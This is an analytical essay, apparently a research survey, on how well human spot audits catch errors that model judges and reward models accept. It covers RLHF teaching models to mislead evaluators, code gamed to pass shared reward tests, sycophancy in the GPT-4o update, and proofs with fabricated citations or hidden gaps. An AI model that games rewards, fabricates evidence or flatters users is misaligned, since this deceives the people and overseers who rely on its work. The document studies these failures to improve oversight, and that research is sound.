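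The readers were three models and 19 students who had passed a screening test. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight with it, with at most four minutes for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The models judged all 40 answers both ways, first giving an immediate verdict and then with some room to reason beforehand.

| Share of verdicts that were right | Answer only | Answer and justification |
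|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models, after brief reasoning | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The justifications did not help the students. Their accuracy fell slightly, but the drop could easily be chance, with about 150 judgements in each condition. The models' rise from 55.0% to 84.8% is larger but partly reflects how the team chose the answers. They picked 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones, and in each group models had accepted ten and rejected ten on an immediate verdict, without a justification. Immediate verdicts were therefore bound to be right only about half the time.

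This selection makes the study more relevant to spot audits than it was meant to be, because the ten wrong answers that models had accepted are false accepts. The students' overall accuracy lets us calculate the minimum share of false accepts they caught. Of the answers they saw without a justification, about a quarter were false accepts, and the students misjudged 16.4%. Even if all their mistakes were on false accepts, they rejected about a third of the false accepts. The true share could be much higher. This minimum applies only to models that answered at once. When the models had room to reason, they were as accurate as the students.

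Zhu and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.5 between students and models and take it as a sign that models can stand in for human raters. But two accurate raters agree often simply because both are usually right. Suppose a student is right 83.6% of the time, a reasoning model is right 85.0% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will then give the same verdict in

0.836 × 0.850 + 0.164 × 0.150 = 73.5%

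of cases. If chance agreement is 50%, as it should be when half the answers are right, this corresponds to a kappa of 0.47. The study measured 0.48. So without justifications, there is hardly any sign that students and models made the same mistakes.

When students and models both read the justification and the models gave an immediate verdict, kappa was 0.50, compared with the 0.43 expected if their errors were independent. On these figures, the students were right on about 69% of the answers that a model misjudged, and on 81% overall. A persuasive justification that misled both could explain this gap, but the gap disappears when the models reason first, and the sample is too small to establish it. Selecting answers based on earlier model verdicts may also have affected the overlap. The safest reading is that people and models did not make nearly identical errors on these problems.

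The rest of the study used only model raters. More accurate models tended to write justifications that made their wrong answers harder to catch, and training on raters' preferences had a similar effect in at least one model. Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help raters catch errors. Making a model sound less certain when it was less confident didn't reliably help either, because a model's confidence often doesn't indicate whether its answer is wrong. Two changes that added information did help. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they differed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. The study doesn't show whether these changes also help people.

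*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) reports a larger comparison on a different kind of task, in which 136 people and four models tried to tell real photographs from synthetic ones. The pictures were like those people submit in consumer disputes, such as photographs of damaged parcels and spoiled food. The team had generated the synthetic images, so the correct answers were known. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with people's.

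Low correlation did not make people good auditors. The models never called a real photograph synthetic, but they caught only 5.9% of the images from the most convincing generator. People were right on 48.5% of those images, so they would presumably reject nearly half of the ones that fooled the models. Guessing would do about as well, and would also reject about half of the real photographs. The models were highly correlated because all four accepted almost everything from the harder generators.

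### Length, fluency and references

People and models are most likely to be fooled by the same answers when both treat the same surface feature as a sign of quality. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators rated model answers over three rounds. They tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Longer and more formal answers seemed more complete and reliable to them, and they missed factual errors. Model judges also often favour longer answers, and in one of Kohli's experiments all nine judges preferred whichever answer came first, despite instructions to ignore the order.

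If people and model judges share a bias, that is a reason to expect them to make the same errors, but it doesn't show how often they do. A model may pass a wrong answer because it is long, while a person who also likes long answers rejects it because they know the subject. To measure the overlap, a study would have to vary length or fluency while keeping the error fixed, and record how people and models judge each version. *Plausibility as Failure* provides evidence only about people.

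A bias toward long, fluent answers would be hard to notice in an audit, even with repeated checks. If 80% of the answers a verifier accepts are right, the odds that any one of them is right are 4 to 1. If reviewers pass 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, each independent pass multiplies those odds by 90/30 = 3. After two passes the odds are 36 to 1, so the answer is 97% likely to be right. But if reviewers also pass 90% of wrong answers that are long and fluent, each pass multiplies the odds for such an answer by 90/90 = 1, and the probability stays at 80% however many reviewers pass it.

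Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that when human and AI reviewers share a bias, a method that treats their verdicts as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Under some conditions, repeated inspection can't distinguish a correct label from a wrong one that the bias supports, because both produce the same pattern of passes. The paper proposes keeping both explanations open and gathering a different kind of evidence when more inspection would be uninformative. In simulations where shared bias made repeated inspection unreliable, this reduced expected losses by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately.

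Reviewers can be asked for a new label instead of an opinion on the existing one, but this helps only if the new label is free of the bias. A reviewer who chooses again between the same two answers sees everything that misled the first reviewer, while solving the problem from scratch avoids exposure to the long, fluent wrong answer.

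## Does training against a reward teach a model to fool human auditors?

The wrong answers in most of these comparisons were ones models happened to produce. Training changes which wrong answers a model produces, because it reinforces errors that the reward fails to penalize. If the reward and a human auditor have the same weak points, the errors that remain after training will tend to be ones the auditor also misses. This follows from how training works, but the size of the effect in ordinary training is much less certain because the main experiment with human evaluators had serious flaws.

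### How training selects errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

A model can raise its score by increasing either the true quality or the bias. It gains little from the noise, which changes each time. A reward hack raises the bias but not the true quality.

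Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition for a behaviour to become more common. In their idealised version of training, the probability of a response y after training is proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(βr(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. The frequency of a behaviour g then changes by

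Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)],

calculated over the model's responses before training. So a behaviour spreads if it goes together with high reward, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

The behaviour that matters for an audit is giving wrong answers that the auditor would accept. In an invented example, a model gives three kinds of answer to some hard questions: right, persuasive but wrong, and clumsy and wrong. The first two kinds get a reward of 1 and the third gets 0, and the auditor accepts exactly the answers that are rewarded. Training makes each rewarded answer nine times as likely as before, relative to an unrewarded one.

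| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30% | 54% |
| Wrong but persuasive | 20% | 36% |
| Wrong and clumsy | 50% | 10% |
| Share of wrong answers the auditor catches | 71% | 22% |

After training, the model is more accurate, but the auditor catches a much smaller share of its remaining errors. The conditional catch rate was zero both before and after training, because the auditor accepted every wrong answer that the reward accepted. The auditor's overall catch rate was higher before training only because many errors were clumsy and the reward caught them too. As training removes those errors, the overall catch rate moves towards the conditional catch rate. An auditor who could see through the persuasive answers would still catch every error.

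The overlap is likely to be large when the reward comes from human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers higher. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made the model agree with users' mistakes more often. On the other questions it made the model agree with them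 less often, so optimisation can also remove errors that people would miss.

Some flaws in a reward affect a model's answers to new questions more than others do. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small open models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question, with little effect on new ones. Rewarding the form of an answer did affect new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, answers to new questions also became longer in all eight runs.

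A model also generalizes from a judge's doubts about a whole kind of question. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers in the training set about capitals of former states, and the model it trained then refused to name 98% of the other such capitals it had known. These were false rejects, but the finding about form also matters for false accepts, because length and fluency sway many readers and are the sort of feature a model can carry from one question to the next.

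### The experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on people, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and argued for its choice. The team trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on users' preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

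For the reading task, the team hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

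| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate | Human false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness hardly changed. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance on the trained model's answers. The false-accept figures compare the two versions of each model on questions that both got wrong, roughly 100 per setting, so they don't just reflect a change in which questions the model failed. The evaluators also didn't try less hard on the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's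 programs than on the earlier version's. Most evaluators judged the trained model's answers less accurately, although the evidence for programs is weaker because only ten people judged them (p = 0.049).

The evaluators' comments suggest that, before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. After RLHF, it still invented evidence, but its arguments were consistent and the invented quotations and statistics supported them. One evaluator cited a fabricated statistic as the reason for agreeing.

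Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and human false accepts rose much less than they had with the imperfect rewards. So RLHF's tendency to produce persuasive errors depends on the reward. For the reading task, though, the control changed two things at once by scoring answers against the correct one and ignoring the argument, which gave the model no reason to argue well. Evaluators often found the resulting arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, which counted as not accepting the answer.

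### Programs that pass both sets of tests

The programming task shows most clearly that human evaluators and an automated reward can miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they first watched how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs. The team therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, defined as the two that the most programs from the untrained model passed. Human verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people, but only 0.49 with true correctness.

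After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first one. One program passed four of the evaluator's tests and left the evaluator completely confident, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set. Running the code didn't expose the error because the evaluator's tests were much like the checks used to compute the reward.

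Selection for wrong programs that pass the reward tests could by itself produce the whole drop in the evaluators' catch rate, even if the model learned nothing about people. Suppose that evaluators catch 85% of wrong programs that fail the two reward tests and 40% of those that pass. If the share of wrong programs that pass rises from a third to 73%, the overall catch rate falls from 70% to 52%, which is about what the study found. These rates are invented, and Wen and colleagues do not report human verdicts separately for wrong programs that passed the reward tests.

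Training may also have made the errors that pass the reward harder to spot, which would have lowered the conditional catch rate too. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators found them harder to follow and relied more on tests. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious edge-case mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

### The re-examination

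Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026, blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference), they argue that the training setup was unrealistic and made reward hacking much more likely.

In the reading task, neither reward model saw the story. Each received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so it could judge how plausible the argument sounded but could not check it. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the story, cut to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86–88% of the cut ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98%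 of the time. If the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't identify it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

They then repaired the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. The reward also rose, so this run showed no reward hacking in the sense of reward rising while accuracy falls.

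A further run makes the cause less clear. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it did not fall while the reward rose. This contradicts their statement at one point that the missing story fully explains the original reward hacking. Switching to a newer model and having it reason first was apparently enough to remove the pattern. The missing story still explains why the original model learned so little. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team lacked the resources for the additional runs needed to separate the other changes.

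Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain the programming model or the model trained on the task-specific reward, although the task-specific reward model had also lacked the story. They found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

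The original authors replied in an online discussion of the re-examination. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, though they accepted that leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They called their experiment a "model organism", a system built to study a particular failure, and maintained that it still shows unintended deception.

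The reply is only partly convincing. The paper had presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention that the reward model lacked the story. The human evaluators had the story, so the reward model was much more limited than the people it stood in for. Wanting to imitate hurried judges also doesn't explain why the model being trained lacked the story too.

But the reply points to a situation where the reading result may still apply. Few people can read a passage of several thousand words in three minutes, so the evaluators also had to rely heavily on the argument. If a verifier doesn't have the evidence and the auditor has no time to consult it, both will judge mainly by how an answer sounds, and training will favour answers that sound right. This claim is narrower than the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading people.

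The repaired run doesn't show how well a spot audit would work either. It measured accuracy, which can rise while the remaining errors become harder to catch, as in the invented example above. After the repair, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody asked people to judge them. Evaluators might well have caught most of those errors.

The programming result is more reliable. Cut-off descriptions could have made more of the programs wrong, but wrong programs still passed both the reward's tests and the evaluators' own. The control trained on the full tests probably had the same length limits. If so, those limits can't explain why human false accepts rose so much more with the two-test reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can teach a model to exploit checks that a reward and an auditor share. The size of the effect in well-built training is still unknown, especially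 for reading and other question answering.

### Training against model judges

More recent experiments have mostly tracked how often a model judge approves outputs during training, without asking people to judge the same outputs. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems against judges that saw no reference answer. In one setting, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. When Wang trained the same model with the true answers as the reward, accuracy rose by about five points.

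Even when a model has learned to fool its judge, a person may be harder to fool. In one of Wang's examples, a strong judge accepted a solution that was correct until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Anyone who redid the sum would reject it, though someone who skimmed the explanation might not. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with larger models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. When they trained a Gemini model against a weaker one, the reward rose while accuracy and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones declined.

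*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three frontier models to check the training verifier, which marked answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria. As training with a weak verifier went on, the panel unanimously rejected a growing share of the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met, from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. This is encouraging for audits, because other checkers caught many errors that the training verifier missed. But the measure can't count errors that the panel also missed.

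*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a model trained against a judge learned to make its errors more convincing. The judge approved these errors when it scored the answer it was shown, but rejected almost all of them when it had to commit to its own answer first. The paper attributes part of the weakness to how the judge evaluates answers. The experiment did not test whether committing to an answer first also helps people.

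An older experiment gives more direct evidence that errors can fool both models and people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), one model learned to write wrong mathematics solutions that a verifier would accept, while the verifier learned to catch them. Over successive rounds, people became less accurate at judging these solutions. The training aimed to produce deceptive solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how often they arise by accident. In the same study, a model rewarded only for correct answers wrote solutions that people with limited time found hard to check, so even a perfect reward may make auditing harder. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) followed up on this work but ran no human experiments.

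The largest recent study with people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on how much conversations changed people's political opinions, then used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points for two open models. Across the study, methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Optimising for a human response can therefore reduce accuracy, but persuasion was the stated aim here, and the participants were not trying to find errors.

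One result points the other way. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), people and several model judges marked 100 answers a model gave to short factual questions before training and 100 it gave after. No model judge accepted an answer that people had rejected, either before or after training. Short factual answers leave little room for persuasion, so this is probably a favourable case. The study also treated the human verdicts as correct, so it could not detect errors that fooled both people and model judges.

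### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), describes what the company's checks had found before the release.

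Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

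The user trial was a poor check on a reward that came partly from users' approval. If people rate agreeable replies highly, those replies earn more reward in training and then look better in the trial. The expert testers were human too, but they judged how the model ought to behave rather than whether they enjoyed the reply, so they had a better chance of noticing the problem. OpenAI concluded that it should give the testers' spot checks more weight.

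The testers succeeded only partly, because they had not explicitly identified sycophancy and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out to be fine, so the episode can't show how reliable vague unease is as a reason to stop a release.

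## Do mathematicians find flaws in proofs that model graders accept?

A mathematician who rejects a proof can usually point to the line that fails, and other people can then check the objection, whereas the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update could not say exactly what was wrong with it. Every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps or known results, so one false step can invalidate an otherwise correct argument. A flawed proof written in ordinary language may read as well as a sound one, and there is no code to run that would expose the error.

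Language models can reach the right answer with a flawed proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people grade thousands of proofs that language models wrote for competition problems. On problems with a known final answer, accuracy fell by almost 30% for OpenAI's o3 and by 8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when the proof also had to be correct.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a research-level example. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had to determine whether a heat equation with random disturbances can have more than one invariant distribution, a probability distribution that stays the same over time. Its proof cited a result as if it held for every starting point, but the result holds only for almost every one. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero, and a second invariant distribution could be concentrated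 entirely on those exceptions, so the proof skipped the hard part of the problem. All three referees rejected it, but Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

### Screening 700 Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent includes a model verifier that reads proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier accepted 212 solutions, which mathematicians then graded.

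| Human verdict on the 212 solutions | Number |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Unclear, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |

Of the 200 solutions with a clear verdict, 137 (68.5%) were false accepts on mathematical grounds alone. The verifier may still have caught most of the wrong solutions. If the agent produced one wrong solution to each of the other 488 problems and the verifier rejected them all, it caught 488 of 625 wrong solutions, or 78%. When nearly all attempts are wrong, even a fairly good verifier accepts more wrong solutions than right ones.

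People caught many errors here that a model had missed. It is harder to say how many they missed themselves, because their own verdicts were the standard. Most of the graders were not specialists in the relevant fields, and their quick first pass left 27 candidates for specialists to vet carefully. The team's count of successful solutions fell after it consulted outside experts, and again after publication. Somewhat reassuringly, every reduction came from finding earlier solutions in the literature, not from finding a mathematical error.

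The 50 solutions to unintended problems are a different kind of false accept. The agent didn't have the conventions that Bloom's site uses, so it often chose the wrong meaning of a technical term with two legitimate ones, such as "convolution". Other problems were missing a condition because of a copying error. In one case the site had copied the problem accurately, but Erdős's own wording was faulty, and the team learned this only by consulting outside experts. As with the ambiguous interceptor specification, a careful reader of the text alone could easily make the same mistake as the model.

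Even the specialists did not always agree on what counts as a proof. Five mathematicians graded a solution that justified an important step with the phrase "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four thought the step was standard enough, but the fifth marked the proof wrong for lack of rigour. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a different solution to the problem.

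### What the First Proof referees caught

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In June 2026, four systems attempted the ten problems in its second batch. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and the others were harnesses, programs that call models many times to work on a problem and check the work. Thirty specialists graded the 39 resulting solutions, two or three to each solution, without knowing which system had written it.

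The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected the other 19. At least five of the rejected solutions were openly incomplete, but many were presented as finished proofs.

The referees repeatedly found solutions that covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly. One solution, to a problem about matroids (abstract models of dependence), was clear until the crucial claim, where it relied on "standard arguments" that were not sufficient and cited several important but unrelated works. In a geometry problem set by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the statement it had to prove, which made the rest of the proof trivial. It attributed the theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers, but all three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

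A reader who judged these proofs by their general quality, or checked a few steps at random, might well have accepted them. The referees knew which step ought to be difficult, and they knew the literature well enough to recognise a citation that could not be right. The harnesses had also tried to check citations, but Abouzaid and colleagues still found many failures.

A further check may add little when the same model does it. On one probability problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its proof on two lemmas, or intermediate results, and cited papers that do not contain them. A UCLA harness built on the same model relied on two very similar lemmas, and its citations didn't support them either. The referees found a counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas. The harness spent $637 on the problem, compared with $16 for the model alone. ProofCouncil, a harness that mainly used the same model but also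 called models from Google and Anthropic, used a different approach and passed.

Others can check a rejection of this kind by working through the counterexample or looking for the theorem in Guth's paper. An acceptance gives them much less to check, because a referee who missed a flaw writes the same report as one who read a sound proof.

The third batch, in October 2026, tested stronger systems. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees again worked blind and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong solutions could now earn negative scores, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no sound proof. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven. Every solution from Humanize, a harness built on an open-weight model, contained major errors.

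These results come close to testing the systems' own judgement, because submitting a solution now carried a risk. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined to answer five problems and submitted solutions to the other five, of which three scored high enough to count as correct. GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten, so three of its solutions fell short. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that experts could still find flaws in proofs that strong systems judged good enough to submit.

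Experts also judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A poor citation doesn't make a proof wrong, but it makes errors harder to find, because a referee can't easily check whether the cited result supports the step that relies on it.

### Where models and graders agree

Human graders have less of an advantage over models on competition problems. The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, most of them at high-school level. Its 13 human graders had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs went to two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels on 90.8% of the proofs it judged, about the same rate as between two human graders.

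Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the double grading that each grader is wrong about 5% of the time. If two graders have the same error rate *p* and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p².

This gives *p* = 5%. But the calculation assumes the very thing that an audit needs to establish. In general, if both graders are wrong about a share *s* of the proofs, they disagree on a share 2(p − s). A disagreement rate of 9.6% therefore means that

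p = 4.8% + s.

If the graders err independently, *s* is about 0.3%. They would agree just as often if they both overlooked the same flaws in 5% of the proofs and each had an error rate of 9.8%. The second possibility deserves some weight, because most disagreements in the corpus arose when one grader overlooked an error, and other trained people may well miss the same flaws.

GPT-5's score has the same uncertainty because it depends on the human labels being correct. The human graders were not fully independent of models either, since after the first few hundred proofs they also saw a model's summary of possible problems.

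Other comparisons report very close agreement, but they measure different things. ProofAutoGrader, a model grader for competition proofs, had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with experts' scores on two sets of problems. Correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a grader that gave every solution one point too many would correlate perfectly with the experts but could pass many proofs that they would fail. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, was right only half the time when it graded individual IMO proofs.

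The verifier in QED, a system that generates proofs, accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts accepted all 17. That is a good record for a strict verifier, but with only 17 proofs, the true share of false accepts could still be about one in six. In a 2026 comparison, cheap model judges and human graders disagreed on 121 of 1,000 verdicts, 45 of which were false accepts. Many of the disagreements came from the scoring scale, so they are weak evidence that either side overlooked a flaw.

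The contrast between competition and research proofs is probably real, but the two settings differ in several ways at once. Competition graders often had an official solution to compare with, and the proofs covered familiar mathematics. The First Proof referees were specialists in each problem's field, and the decisive evidence was often in papers that few people know. A spot auditor without that knowledge would have little of the referees' advantage.

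### Errors that people missed

Models also find flaws that people have missed. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested OSVerify, the checker they present in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, on an earlier version of a paper that proved the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. OSVerify found a mistake that both human review and twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

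This is a rare recorded example of an error that both people and models missed. Before OSVerify found it, the human and model reviews would have appeared to support each other on that point. OSVerify is also model-based but works differently from the model review, which had missed the error even when repeated 12 times.

OSVerify also found mistakes in papers already published in leading mathematical journals, and their authors revised them. Human referees had presumably read those papers. In another trial, OSVerify reviewed 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics, and found nontrivial mistakes in all 11. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after the corrections. OpenAI's internal models had overlooked these errors, so the trial shows one model-based checker catching what others missed, but it is little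 evidence about whether people would have missed them. Nie and colleagues present all these cases as illustrations, so they don't provide a rate.

OSVerify separates two jobs that a reviewer normally does together. One model looks for possible errors, first in the whole proof and then in smaller and smaller parts. Another model receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error, and decides whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof if the second model confirms any proposed error.

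OSVerify is based on the idea that confirming a particular error is easier than discovering one. On three sets of problems, Nie and colleagues compared it with a vote among repeated judgements of the whole proof. They used the same open-weight model for both methods and limited false rejects to 5%. On problems from the Putnam competition, voting caught 38.4% of wrong proofs and OSVerify caught 70.4%. On research problems from First Proof, voting caught 35.9% and OSVerify caught 58.0%. Adding more votes improved the voting method only up to a point, as one would expect if a model keeps overlooking the same flaws.

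Such gains reduce the number of wrong proofs that reach a human expert. If a share *p* of all proofs is right, the checker catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, and it wrongly rejects a share *f* of the right ones, then the number of proofs an expert reads for each right one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f)).

If one proof in ten is correct, then with the Putnam figures the expert would read about 6.8 proofs for each correct one when the checker uses voting, and about 3.8 when it uses OSVerify.

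OSVerify still passed 42% of the research proofs that people had identified as wrong. The study used weak models to imitate problems beyond a checker's ability, and it chose the rejection thresholds on the same proofs it used for testing. A frontier model would probably do better, but the result shows why experts can remain useful even after a verifier improves substantially.

### Checking a proof in pieces

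Barkallah and colleagues also divide proofs into smaller parts, but they rewrite the proofs first. In their method, *pseudo-formalization*, a model turns a proof into a series of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them in ordinary language. A model then checks one module at a time, assuming that the earlier results it uses are correct. Another model decides whether any reported problems are serious enough to reject the proof. The whole procedure runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

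In one example, a proof for a 2024 IMO problem, an early lemma showed that a set of numbers cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later step used the lemma as if it had shown that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but contains both a positive and a negative number. In a long proof, a reader may remember the lemma only roughly and miss the change. The rewritten version places the lemma's exact wording next to the step that uses it, and the checker caught the error.

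On competition proofs, pseudo-formalization found about 90% of the wrong steps. A model that read the whole proof at once found about as many, but raised more false alarms. On research papers, which are longer, pseudo-formalization found clearly more of the errors than that model did. The model that rewrites the proof for pseudo-formalization may change its meaning, so Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the two versions and repair any differences.

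The research benchmarks contain only errors that somebody noticed, a limitation that matters more for comparing models with people. One benchmark contains 100 papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. The other contains 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, with 24 errors that the referees had reported.

Suppose a proof has three errors and the referees found two of them. A model finds one of those two and also the third. The benchmark will show that the model found half of the known errors and that half of its reports were false alarms, when it actually found two of the three errors and raised no false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the research papers, where they describe their count of false alarms as an upper bound.

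Because a benchmark built from referee reports lists only errors that referees found, it can measure how many of those errors a model also finds, but not whether the model or the referees find more. To credit the model with an error the referees missed, an expert would have to examine each apparent false alarm, as experts did with the errors that OSVerify reported.

### What remains after a computer check

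A fully formal proof removes most of the difficulty. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic and what has already been proved. If a step is missing, the check fails, and neither a fluent argument nor an appeal to "standard arguments" can change that.

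Until recently, this method was practical for few research results. Feng and colleagues point out that only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, so writing a formal proof often means formalizing a lot of background first. That is changing quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14 others.

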